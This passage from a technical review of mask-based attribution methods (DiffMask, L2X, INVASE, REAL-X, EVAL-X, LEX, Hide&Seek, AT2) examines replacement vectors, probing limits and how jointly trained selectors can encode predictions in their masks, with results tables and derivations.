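Sharing the vector prevents this only to the extent that the data is varied. Suppose the model gives 98% of reviews a 0.97 probability of being positive and the other 2% a probability of 0.03. If the vector makes the model output 0.95 for a fully masked review, the divergence is 0.004 for each positive review and 2.80 for each negative one. The average is 0.06, which is under a limit of 0.1. DiffMask would therefore satisfy its constraint on average while returning an empty explanation for every review, including the negative ones whose predictions it reverses. With a learned replacement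 and unbalanced data, checking the divergence separately for each predicted class would reveal this failure.

A shared vector can also take on a default meaning. In the digit task, b might behave like a 1, so the probes could hide all the 1s and keep everything else, and the network would still count correctly. The sparsity penalty for this mask is higher than for one that hides the irrelevant digits when those are common, and lower when they are rare. The mask then shows where the input differs from the default, and a reader who took b for a neutral blank would wrongly conclude that the network ignores 1s.

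A learned replacement b needs to be trained on many inputs and then held constant, including when a mask is fitted to a new example. Running the model on b alone is a further check that takes little compute and shows what the model predicts when everything is masked.

### What a layer "knows"

De Cao and colleagues claim that DiffMask does more than find a sufficient set of tokens. They compare it to probing classifiers, small models that predict some property of the input from a network's hidden states, and say that DiffMask reveals what the network "knows" at each layer. On their reading, if the score for "and" falls at layer 3, the model has determined by that layer that it doesn't need the word.

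*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives the standard objection to this kind of inference: an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but later computation may never use it. An inaccurate probe is ambiguous too, since the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021, as *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts, that probes can be highly accurate for properties that the model doesn't need for its task.

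The objection carries over to DiffMask. Suppose the state of "funny" at layer 4 encodes that the word expresses approval and that another word in the sentence does too. A probe with one hidden layer can combine these two facts and vote to drop "funny" as redundant. The model itself may never combine them, and may instead add up the approval from both words, as the digit network counts every 8. In that case, the probe reintroduces hindsight bias by computing something that the model never does.

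Probes can also miss what a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a single network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which processes patches of an image as tokens, to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens, and compared the results with those of activation patching, where they copied a token's state from one image's run into another's and checked whether the prediction changed.

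| Tokens | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Classification token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Classification token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most surprising. Huang and Chang used two images of the same object, one with a second object and one without. Copying the shared object's middle-layer state from the two-object image into the other changed the prediction from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same shape in both. The state evidently contained information about the total that the linear probe could barely detect. With more objects, the effect was only partial. In one case, copying a single state changed the prediction from 1 to 2 rather than to the correct 3. They checked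 the pattern on 20 pairs of images, all with one trained network, so the experiment shows that such mismatches occur but gives little evidence of how common they are.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models. It splits activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Many features that a probe relies on seem to have little influence on what the model does.

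The best defense of DiffMask is that it tests its probes' masks on the model itself. The probes learn from the change in output when the model runs again without the tokens they dropped, so dropping a necessary token raises the loss. An ordinary probe instead learns to match labels that a researcher chose, and training it requires no intervention on the model. However a DiffMask probe arrived at its mask, the claim that the model gives nearly the same output on the masked input is causal, and anyone can check it.

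This reply holds fully for the mask but only partly for the layer. The second run of the model tests whether "and" is dispensable, but not whether the model had computed this by layer 3, because DiffMask removes the word from the input and reruns the model from the first layer. The layer at which a score falls shows only when a small network, reading one token's state, can first predict that the token is dispensable. An early fall is still useful, because it shows that the token's redundancy is predictable well before the output.

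The version that masks hidden states gives stronger evidence about what a layer uses, because it intervenes at that layer. It should handle both difficult cases in Huang and Chang's counting network correctly. It could mask the object patches in the final layers, where their states no longer affect the output, and it would have to keep some of them in the middle layers, provided its probes could tell which ones mattered. This is a prediction, because replacing a state with a learned vector is a different intervention from replacing it with another image's activation, but it would be easy to test.

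A provable guarantee about a mask also doesn't ensure that its scores are good explanations. Parveen (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, built gates into a classifier of lung nodules so that, for a fixed gate pattern, the output provably doesn't depend on the closed tokens. The classifier and a version without gates both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84. But other attribution methods, applied to the finished model, ranked the tokens better than its own gates did. When Parveen retrained the model on shuffled labels, the new gate maps were as similar to the original ones as the maps from two ordinary training runs were to each other. Unlike DiffMask's gates, these were part of the model and trained with it, so the finding doesn't directly apply to DiffMask. Shuffling the labels would still be a good control for DiffMask, because heatmaps that stayed the same after the model was retrained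 on shuffled labels would reflect the input's appearance more than how the model makes its predictions.

A probe that reads hidden states could also encode the model's prediction in the pattern of tokens it keeps, because states near the output already contain that prediction.

### DiffMask for images

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos et al., 2023) adapts the method to vision transformers. A 12-layer network gets 14 gates: one for the patch embeddings, one for the same embeddings with position information added, and one for each layer. Each gate also takes the original patch embedding as input. As in the original method, a shared learned vector replaces the masked patches. To produce the final heatmap, the method multiplies the gates' expected values instead of sampled ones.

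Nalmpantis and colleagues first tested Vision DiffMask on a counting task of their own. Each image is a 3 × 3 grid with some red patches and the rest in six other colours, and the network counts the red ones. They reason that the network needs either all the red patches or all the others. The others can be enough if the network treats the learned vector b as red, because replacing the red patches with b then changes nothing. In their example grids, Vision DiffMask was the only method that consistently highlighted one of these two sets. They give no score over a larger set of grids, so the claim rests on the examples. Because either set is accepted, the explanation for a grid with two red patches could be those two or the other seven, depending on b.

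On the CIFAR-10 photographs they compared Vision DiffMask with Grad-CAM and two methods based on attention. They removed patches in order of their scores and recorded the area under the resulting curves:

| Removal order and measure | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores first, divergence (lower is better) | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
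| Lowest scores first, accuracy (higher is better) | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Highest scores first, divergence (higher is better) | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
| Highest scores first, accuracy (lower is better) | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Vision DiffMask was clearly the best at finding patches that the classifier can do without, which is what its loss rewards. It did worse than Grad-CAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues at finding the patches whose removal does the most damage. Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute this to the mask's hard boundaries. Because the scores are close to all-or-nothing, they barely rank the patches within a highlighted aeroplane, so the first ones removed are more or less arbitrary. Another possible reason is that the objective favours patches that are enough to preserve a prediction, and these need not be necessary for it.

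Training was much less stable than expected from the original DiffMask's five seeds. Even with the best settings, it converged for some random seeds and diverged for others. After an extensive search, the team chose initial masks that hide about 30% of the image. When the initial masks hid much more, the network received too little of the image to learn a useful replacement vector, and training ended with everything masked. When they hid nothing, the method never started masking.

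Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute the first failure to the multiplier falling to 0, which leaves only the reward for hiding patches. But their objective should raise the multiplier whenever the divergence is over the limit, so the collapse may have come more from how the optimiser handled the multiplier than from the objective itself. Arora and colleagues similarly say that mask learning in general needs a lot of manual tuning and often trains unstably.

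The method takes little compute to run once training has succeeded. Training the CIFAR-10 version took 10 hours on one consumer graphics card, and adapting it to ImageNet took another 18 hours.

### From tokens to components, and back

Much of the work that followed DiffMask kept its gates but changed what they mask. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) puts a gate on every message between two nodes of a graph network and, like DiffMask, trains the gates across the whole dataset. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) looks for a small share of neurons, such as 1% to 5%, whose values can be changed to systematically alter the probability of a grammatical word form.

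*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) uses a method called DiffMask+ to find which of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small are responsible for stereotyped pronouns. DiffMask+ replaces a head's output with the output the same head gives on a contrasting sentence, rather than with a learned vector. This avoids the problem in DiffMask's ablation, because there is no trained vector that could learn the prediction. However, the result depends on the choice of contrasting sentence.

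These masks describe components, and a component mask can be the same for every input to a task. Arora and colleagues' method likewise learns one ordering of components for a dataset. A mask over words has to change with the sentence, so it needs something like DiffMask's probes. *Learning to Explain* (2023) keeps the probes but does not freeze the hidden states they read. Its explainer for vision transformers starts as a copy of the model, with a small network on top of each token that scores the corresponding patch. Training can then make the copy differ from the original, which may produce better masks, but those masks are not evidence of what the original model's layers contain. The same is true of masks from Berman and colleagues' DNA explainer, which is also a separate network.

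The closest recent relative for large language models reads attention weights instead of hidden states. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, which estimates how much each earlier token influenced a passage that the model generated. Attention weights record how much a model draws on each earlier token, but a plain average over all the attention heads is an unreliable guide to influence. AT2 learns one coefficient θ per head, and the score of token i is

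wᵢ = Σ θₕ · (average attention from the generated passage to token i in head h)

where the sum runs over every head in every layer. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes each token with probability ½, records how the probability of the passage changes, and adjusts θ until the summed scores of the remaining tokens track those changes. It removes a token by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads, so there is no replacement vector to learn or to choose. The model may still respond oddly to so many gaps, as with any blank that it didn't meet in training.

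Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which took roughly 64,000 forward passes. A method that fits a new linear model to every passage needs at least 32 forward passes per passage for similar quality, so AT2 makes up for its training compute after about 2,000 explanations. Once trained, AT2 produces an explanation in less than half the time of a single forward pass. It matched the per-passage method run with many removals on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model, where it traced answers back to earlier reasoning steps. Coefficients learned on a general dataset also worked well on specific tasks.

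Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to delete the less important passages from the context of HotpotQA questions, which improved the models' answers. This shows that the scores are useful, but a method could produce such a gain by finding passages relevant to the question, even if the model had not originally relied on them. The comparison with actual removals is better evidence of what the model relied on.

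AT2 shares DiffMask's main safeguard, since one set of coefficients must work for every input and can use only what the model computed on the full text. It has far less freedom than a probe with a hidden layer, so it is less likely to compute something the model didn't. Its scores estimate the effect of removing a token when about half of the others are missing, whereas DiffMask looks for a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. On the digit task, AT2 would therefore credit every 8 for pushing the answer towards yes, even without a rule against hindsight.

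## How a mask can reveal the prediction

When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selector can encode the prediction in the pattern of tokens it keeps, and the predictor can learn to decode that pattern. The pair can then predict accurately even when the mask hides almost everything the prediction depends on. If a DiffMask probe encoded the prediction this way, there would be no reason to expect the right output, because the model is frozen and can't learn the pattern.

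### Training a selector with its predictor

The joint approach began with text. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a selector to pick a short extract from a document, called a rationale, and a predictor to work from the rationale alone. They and their successors minimise much the same loss over both networks at once:

average of [−log q(y | z·x + (1−z)·b) + λ·R(z)]

Here y is the label, q is the probability that the predictor gives it, and R is a penalty that grows with the number of kept features. The selector reads all of x before it draws z. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) writes L2X and INVASE, two later methods for any kind of data, in this form. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) adds Lei's rationales to the list.

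Lei's penalty has two parts, λ₁·Σzᵢ for the number of words kept and λ₂·Σ|zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| for switches between kept and hidden words. Keeping two neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence adds 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the penalty, while keeping two separated words adds 2λ₁ + 4λ₂, so training pushes the selector towards phrases. Because the masks are binary, Lei's team estimated gradients with REINFORCE.

Bastings and colleagues replaced the binary draws in 2019 with HardKuma gates, which work much like hard concrete gates. Each gate starts from a Kumaraswamy variable,

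k = (1 − (1−u)^(1/β))^(1/α)

where u is uniform between 0 and 1 and the selector outputs the shape parameters α and β. Stretching and clipping k then gives exact zeros and ones. With α = β = 1 and end points of −0.1 and 1.1, a gate is exactly 0 in a twelfth of draws, exactly 1 in another twelfth, and fractional in the rest. Other shapes push more of the draws to the ends. Bastings and colleagues also set a target for the share of words kept and enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier, so nobody had to guess λ.

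L2X (2018) fixes the maximum number of features, k, in advance and samples a relaxed mask of that size, so its loss is only the first term, −log q. To explain an existing classifier, L2X takes the labels y from that classifier's outputs, but it still trains a new network as the predictor. INVASE (2019) gives each feature its own probability of being kept and uses the L0 penalty, so the number of kept features can vary between inputs. It trains with REINFORCE, and its baseline is the loss of a classifier given all the features.

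### A code made of positions

Suppose the task is to classify 784-pixel images into ten classes, with the pixels and classes both numbered. The selector determines the class, c, and keeps only pixel c. The predictor receives that pixel and 783 blanks. It can ignore the pixel's value because the position alone identifies the class.

This pair reaches the lowest loss possible with one kept pixel. The selector does the classification itself and encodes the class in the mask, so if it always finds the right class, −log q can fall to 0 and only the penalty λ remains. A selector that kept 40 pixels of the digit's outline instead of encoding the class would have a penalty of 40λ for the same accuracy.

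Jethani and colleagues showed that training can produce such solutions. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, L2X classified 96.0% of test images correctly from a single selected pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network given whole images.

The real task is a little harder than the invented one because L2X hides a pixel by multiplying it by zero, and the background of an MNIST image is already zero. Keeping a background pixel therefore looks the same as keeping nothing, so the selector has to find a lit pixel in a position that stands for the right class. Strokes pass through many positions, so this is evidently not very difficult.

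### What the joint objective rewards

Jethani and colleagues prove two results about this objective. One applies when the input fully determines the label. In that case, if there are no more classes than features and the penalty rises with every extra feature, the best selector keeps at most one feature per input.

The proof uses the fact that D features give D masks that keep exactly one feature, which is enough to assign each class its own mask. The selector computes the class and outputs the corresponding mask, and the predictor identifies the class from the mask. No solution can predict better than this, and every solution that keeps more features incurs a higher penalty.

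The same argument works with more classes if the mask can keep a few more features. The number needed is the smallest J for which the number of masks keeping at most J features is at least the number of classes. For example, a 250-token DNA sequence has 31,125 masks that keep exactly two tokens, more than enough to give each of 1,878 genera its own mask. The code can also handle uncertain labels, because a mask can represent a probability instead of a class. For a two-class problem on MNIST-sized images, the position of a single kept pixel could encode one of 784 levels of confidence.

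The other result concerns features that only determine which branch of a process applies. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin value, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the value is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A full explanation would keep the troponin value and one of the two images, for a penalty of 2λ.

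A jointly trained selector and predictor can leave troponin out of the selected features. The selector uses troponin to choose between the cardiac image and the X-ray, and the predictor can infer how to interpret the image from which one is present. The prediction is as good as when troponin is included, and the penalty is only λ. The general proof compares the same two solutions for any decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features, and shows that the loss is lower when the features that only control the branching are omitted. The explanations would then give no sign that troponin mattered, though it affected every prediction.

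### Training the predictor on random masks

A selector can pass the class to the predictor through the mask because the predictor learns which masks go with which classes. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, trains a separate network on inputs where each feature is hidden independently with probability one half. Because these masks are random, their pattern doesn't help the network, which learns the probability of the label given the visible values. Its performance on inputs masked by the selector then shows how well the kept values alone predict the label.

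An older test called ROAR retrains a network on inputs masked according to the explanation. It would not detect the problem, because the new network could also learn to infer the prediction from the mask.

REAL-X turns the test into a method. It trains its predictor on coin-flip masks and its selector to do well with that predictor, using REBAR gradients. To check that any gain came from this change, Jethani and colleagues also ran BASE-X, which has the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains both networks jointly. These are the MNIST results:

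| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

Without the code, predictions from L2X's single pixels would score about the same as answering "1" for every test image. Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in how the predictor learns. BASE-X appeared to mark the digits 1 and 7 by keeping a few pixels or none. INVASE's low score may have another cause, since it kept much the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could reveal little about the digit.

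On chest X-rays labelled as normal or showing an enlarged heart, the three joint methods fell to between 51.7% and 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to chance. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 of these images by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29. The radiologists' rankings are useful independent evidence because EVAL-X and REAL-X's predictor are trained with the same procedure, and EVAL-X might favour REAL-X for that reason alone.

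Jethani and colleagues also used three synthetic datasets with 11 independent features, in which the sign of the last feature determines which formula produces the label. REAL-X selected this switch feature every time, while the joint methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time, depending on the method and dataset. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. On one dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

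EVAL-X's accuracy score barely dropped when explanations left out the switch. On the same dataset, BASE-X kept the switch in only 35% of cases but scored 68.5%, compared with 68.6% for REAL-X. A good EVAL-X score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation includes everything that mattered.

### Codes that pass the test

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that explanations can also be designed to pass EVAL-X. For each film review, it chooses words by how much more likely they are under the predicted label, using nothing from the classifier except its labels. Ten such words gave 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the cutoff for detecting encoding.

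Suppose 60% of reviews containing "funny" are positive, and 40% of those containing "dull" are. When a review contains both words, a selector keeps "funny" if the classifier predicts "positive" and "dull" if it predicts "negative". EVAL-X gives "positive" a probability of about 0.6 when "funny" is visible and about 0.4 when "dull" is visible. The more likely label always matches the prediction, so the explanation counts as accurate on every such review, even though each word is only weak evidence by itself. The rest of the information comes from the selector's choice of which word to keep.

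EVAL-X does not detect this because it was trained on inputs whose words were masked at random. It evaluates "funny" as if the word had been kept by chance, although the selector kept it because the prediction was positive.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses conditional dependence to define encoding in a way that covers such cases. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected still helps to predict the label once their values are known. With the pixel code, almost all the information about the label is in the selected pixel's position rather than its value. With the film review, the value "funny" alone gives odds of 60 to 40, but knowing the selection rule makes the prediction certain. A selector that always kept the same three features would not encode by this definition, however badly those features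 predicted the label.

### Too many subsets to learn

Training a predictor on random masks is much harder than training it on the selector's masks alone. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) object in *Hide&Seek* that, with random masks, the predictor must work well on any of exponentially many subsets of the features. Jethani and colleagues could train a separate network for each subset of eleven features, because there are only 2,048, and EVAL-X's scores came within 0.03 of the separate networks' scores on the area under the ROC curve. The same comparison is not feasible for an MNIST image, whose pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets.

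The problem is worst for sparse masks. Flipping a fair coin for each of 784 pixels keeps 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so a mask that keeps 50 pixels is 24 standard deviations away. The predictor's training effectively never includes such masks, yet a good selector should produce them. With 11 features, as in the synthetic tests, 11% of coin-flip masks keep three or fewer, so those tests barely expose the problem. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that it explains why REAL-X's predictions worsen as its masks become sparser. Drawing a different masking rate for each training example, as Steerling's training does, would at least include some sparse masks.

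Senetaire and colleagues argue that when a constant replaces the hidden features, the ideal predictor has to change abruptly as features disappear, and a neural network has trouble fitting such jumps. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant that real features never take, so that the predictor can't confuse it with data. But when Senetaire's team varied the constant from −10 to 9 on one synthetic dataset, feature selection and accuracy both got much worse outside −1 to 1.

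### The mask as a latent variable

Senetaire and colleagues offer a different account of what these methods are doing. They treat the mask as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model averages over when it predicts:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x)·p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over all masks. The selector outputs p(z | x), and the importance map is the average mask under this distribution. Training then uses maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a statistical model, with a penalty on the size of the mask. The framework is called LEX.

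The objectives of L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and Lei's team are lower bounds on this likelihood, because they average the logarithm over masks, whereas LEX takes the logarithm of the average. Suppose a selector draws two masks equally often, and the right label gets a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The average probability is 0.5, which gives LEX a loss of 0.69. The older objectives average the two losses, 0.11 and 2.30, to get 1.20. LEX therefore penalizes a selector less for sometimes drawing a useless mask, so a single draw may be misleading.

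The framework also separates the choice of replacement from the rest of the method. Senetaire and colleagues use multiple imputation, which fills the hidden features with random draws from a model of the data, ideally conditioned on the visible features, and averages the predictions over the draws. A lone visible pixel no longer stands out because plausible pixels surround it, which makes it harder for the predictor to detect which features the selector kept.

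To test this on images, they put an MNIST digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order, with the digit as the label. The clothing gives no information about the digit, so any pixel selected there is an error and suggests that the predictor is using the mask's pattern. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, fewer of them fell on the clothing with multiple imputation than with a constant fill, whether the predictor was trained jointly or separately, as in REAL-X. But multiple imputation did no better than a constant fill on photographs of faces labelled by whether the person was smiling.

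### Hiding part of every feature

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, returns to joint training and removes the blank. One network outputs a continuous mask and the other predicts from

z·x + (1−z)·x̂

where x̂ contains a fresh random value for each feature, taken from that feature's values elsewhere in the training data. If the mask entry for age is 0.2, the predictor receives 20% of this person's age and 80% of some other person's. Ordinary gradient descent trains both networks together. A feature counts as selected if its entry is above 0.5.

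The loss is the prediction error plus λₜ times the average mask entry. The weight λₜ grows during training:

λₜ = (t/T)²·λ_max

Here t is the current pass through the data and T is the total number of passes. Halfway through training, the weight is a quarter of its final value, so the predictor learns which features are useful before the penalty becomes strong. Across the study's six synthetic datasets, the average F1 for finding the right features was 97 with this schedule and 83 when the weight grew linearly to the same maximum.

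Ellinson and colleagues also extend the theory of encoding to any switch feature, meaning one that affects the label only through the range its value falls in. Their example is a café whose profits depend on coffee and hot chocolate sales on cold days, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales on warm ones. Temperature is important every day. But if a selector that always keeps temperature is changed to hide it on warm days, a jointly trained predictor can learn that a blank means "warm", so the predictions stay the same and the penalty falls.

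The same trick works with whichever range is most common. Joint training with a blank can therefore reach a solution that has a lower loss than the intended one and hides the switch at least as often as its most common range occurs. If 60% of days are warm, this solution hides the switch on at least 60% of days. If the switch depends on the sign of a standard normal variable, the lower bound is 50%.

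These solutions exist, but training may fail to find them or may find worse ones. In the synthetic datasets with a switch, the two branches use different features, so Jethani's argument about branching already permits a solution that hides the switch every time. In Ellinson's runs, INVASE identified the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X had medians of 100%. When the researchers corrected INVASE's mistakes on the switch by hand, it found at least 99.8% of the important features, so nearly all its misses were the switch.

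For the datasets with a switch, the table shows what percentage of the important features each method found and what percentage of the features it selected were irrelevant.

| Features in the two branches | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 3–6 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 90 / 4 | 44 / 65 |
| 1–2 or 7–10 | 97 / 3 | 88 / 9 | 83 / 1 | 53 / 57 |
| 3–6 or 7–10 | 98 / 4 | 91 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 53 / 47 |

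The low scores in the L2X column are probably due partly to how L2X was set up, since Jethani and colleagues found that it recovered about 80% of the important features on the same three problems, also with 10,000 training examples. Hide&Seek's speed is less open to doubt. It took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE, partly because its networks are far smaller.

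Hide&Seek's lead shrank when Ellinson and colleagues added 89 irrelevant features. Its F1 scores on the three switch datasets were then 66, 77 and 70, compared with 68 on all three for REAL-X and 53, 63 and 84 for INVASE.

### Draws that ignore the other features

Ellinson and colleagues argue that encoding becomes impossible if the masked input has the same distribution as real data, because the predictor then can't distinguish replaced features from original ones. They say that, for all-or-nothing masks, drawing the hidden features conditionally on the kept ones gives the masked input this distribution. Hide&Seek instead draws each feature independently and uses fractional masks.

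Independent draws can be inconsistent with the kept features. Suppose the switch is one of 11 standard normal variables with pairwise correlations of 0.9. The other ten predict it with an error that has a standard deviation of about 0.33, but an independent draw typically differs from their prediction by about 1.4, roughly four times as much. A predictor could in principle learn to recognise these inconsistent draws and treat them like a blank.

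Fractional masks leave a trace even when the features are independent, because a mixture of two values varies less than either value alone.

In practice, Hide&Seek's predictor doesn't seem to have used either clue. Ellinson and colleagues raised the correlation from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and Hide&Seek selected the switch at least 99.4% of the time at every step. It also had the best F1 for all the important features. They then tried knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the dependence between features and come closer to conditional draws. Knockoffs did no better on five of the six original datasets and did worse on the sixth, where the share of important features found fell from 98% to 89%.

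Correlated features caused other errors in a test with real credit-card data and synthetic labels. Hide&Seek had the highest F1 on all three problems where a customer's age was the switch (74, 81 and 71), but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On one problem without a switch, it scored 67, compared with 100 for INVASE.

Conditional draws wouldn't give a complete guarantee either. The argument that the masked input looks like real data holds for a fixed set of kept features, but a selector chooses the set after seeing the input. Ellinson and colleagues point this out for knockoffs, and it applies to exact conditional draws too. For example, suppose the only feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the feature. If the selector keeps the feature when it is 1 and replaces it with a fair coin flip when it is 0, the predictor receives a 1 three-quarters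 of the time instead of half, and a 0 always means that the label is 0.

In this example, the masked feature carries 0.31 bits about the label. It would carry 0.19 bits if the selector kept the feature at random half of the time, so the choice of mask leaks some information even though the replacement is a perfect conditional draw. A blank would leak much more, because it would reveal the label completely while hiding the feature just as often. Random replacement reduces the leak without eliminating it, and the experiments suggest that the reduction is enough to remove the incentive to hide the switch.

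### When the model is frozen

A frozen model can't learn that pixel number 7 stands for the digit 7, so most of the failures above disappear when the mask explains a trained model and that same model processes the masked input. When L2X explains a trained classifier, however, it trains a new predictor on the masked inputs, and that predictor can still learn such a code. Senetaire and colleagues call this arrangement surrogate post-hoc.

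A frozen model may still respond to the shape of a mask. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise white digits on black, and masking turns hidden pixels black. The input is a plain white square that the classifier happens to classify as an 8. A mask that keeps only an 8-shaped region of the square preserves the prediction, because the masked image is now a picture of an 8. This requires no further training, because the classifier has already learned to treat black pixels as background.

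A selector may also be able to exploit quirks of a predictor that doesn't adapt to it. REAL-X's predictor learns only from random masks, yet accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.8% to 86.7% when EVAL-X, which is trained the same way, classified the digits from the selected pixels instead. The selector may have found masks that happened to work with its own predictor. Such masks still accurately show how that particular network behaves, but they are weaker evidence of which pixels carry information about the digit.

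One can test for a code directly by keeping the mask chosen for one input and filling it with values from another:

f(z(x)·x′ + (1−z(x))·b)

Suppose x is an 8 and x′ is a 3. If the model still predicts "8" when the mask for x is applied to x′, the prediction comes from the shape of the mask. A predictor that used the pixel code would fail this test as long as the kept pixel remained visible. The classifier given an 8 cut from a white square would also fail.

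The test can't detect a selector that picks "funny" or "dull" to match the prediction, because the model does respond to the values in that case. Freezing the model doesn't prevent this either. Any explainer with access to the answer can select evidence that points towards it, even if the explainer isn't a mask network. On one task that Puli and colleagues examined, explanations generated by a large language model also encoded the answer. DiffMask limits this by having its lower probes select inputs before the model has computed the answer. For other masks, hiding the selected words and checking whether the prediction changes would at least show whether the prediction depended on them.

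## Trained scores and expectations over masks

After a mask passes such checks, the next step is to turn it into a score for each word. Training a sampled mask gives a distribution over masks, and there are several ways to reduce one gate's distribution to a score. Other methods compute scores without training a mask, by averaging the model's output over random masks. A score of 0.8 from a trained mask means something different from a 0.8 computed by averaging, even though the heatmaps look alike.

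### Three numbers from one gate

With DiffMask's settings (τ = 0.2, l = −0.2, r = 1) and a location of γ = 0, a hard concrete gate is non-zero with probability 0.58. Its mean is about 0.47, while the noise-free value that Louizos and colleagues use after training is 0.40.

| Location γ | Probability of a non-zero gate | Average gate | Noise-free gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
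| −1.7 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |

The choice matters in the second row, where the noise-free gate is 0. This value suggests that training removed the feature, but the model received at least part of it in a fifth of the training draws. The noise-free formula clips a single value at 0, while the average includes the draws above 0.

De Cao and colleagues report the probability that a gate is non-zero (the keep-probability) because only an exact zero guarantees that none of the feature gets through. The average gate value doesn't distinguish how often a feature gets through from how much of it does. A gate that equals 0.47 in every draw has the same average as one that equals 1 in 47% of draws and 0 in the rest, but the first never removes the feature, so its keep-probability is 1, while the second's is 0.47. The L0 penalty also penalizes the keep-probability, so the reported score is the quantity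 that training was meant to lower.

De Cao and colleagues rightly say that a score near zero has a very clear interpretation, since the model almost never receives that feature. A keep-probability of 0.02, for example, means that the masked model worked without the word in 98% of draws, given the features that the other gates let through. Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret.

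### The best mask is all-or-nothing

Suppose the gates are binary and independent, each feature has its own keep-probability, and the penalty weight λ is fixed. Writing ℓ(z) for the loss of a mask z before the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = E[ℓ(z)] + λ(π₁ + … + πₙ)

No distribution can cost less than the best single mask, and any set of graded scores can be turned into a mask of zeros and ones without raising the cost. To see why, fix every keep-probability except πᵢ. Then

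J = πᵢ·(average loss with i kept + λ) + (1−πᵢ)·(average loss with i hidden) + a constant

which is a straight line in πᵢ. A straight line on the interval from 0 to 1 is lowest at one of its ends, so moving πᵢ to that end doesn't raise J. Doing the same for each of the other features in turn leaves a mask of zeros and ones that costs no more than the starting point. Some all-or-nothing mask is therefore always optimal, and a graded optimum is possible only where the line is flat and several values tie.

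For the OR model, with a loss of 1 minus the output, the objective is

J = (1−π₁)(1−π₂) + λ(π₁ + π₂)

The loss is 1 when the mask keeps neither feature, λ when it keeps one, and 2λ when it keeps both. For any λ between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when the mask keeps one feature, and nothing in the model determines which. The scores are therefore (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the starting point and the random draws. Someone who saw only one of these masks would conclude that one feature mattered and the other didn't.

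Repeating the training with different random seeds would reveal the tie. If half of the runs keep one feature and half keep the other, the average score is ½ for both. These averages summarize the runs, but using them as gate probabilities gives a poor mask distribution. At λ = 0.2, two independent gates with π = ½ give an expected objective value of 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 that each run achieved.

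The proof requires binary gates. Changing the location parameter of a hard concrete gate affects both the probability that the gate is non-zero and the sizes of its fractional values, so the expected loss is not necessarily linear in the keep-probability.

### When two features must share a score

A network that predicts masks may be unable to distinguish two features. In De Cao and colleagues' digit task, for example, an early probe has to give every 8 in a sequence the same keep-probability.

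If the two features of the OR model must share one π, the objective becomes

J = (1−π)² + 2λπ

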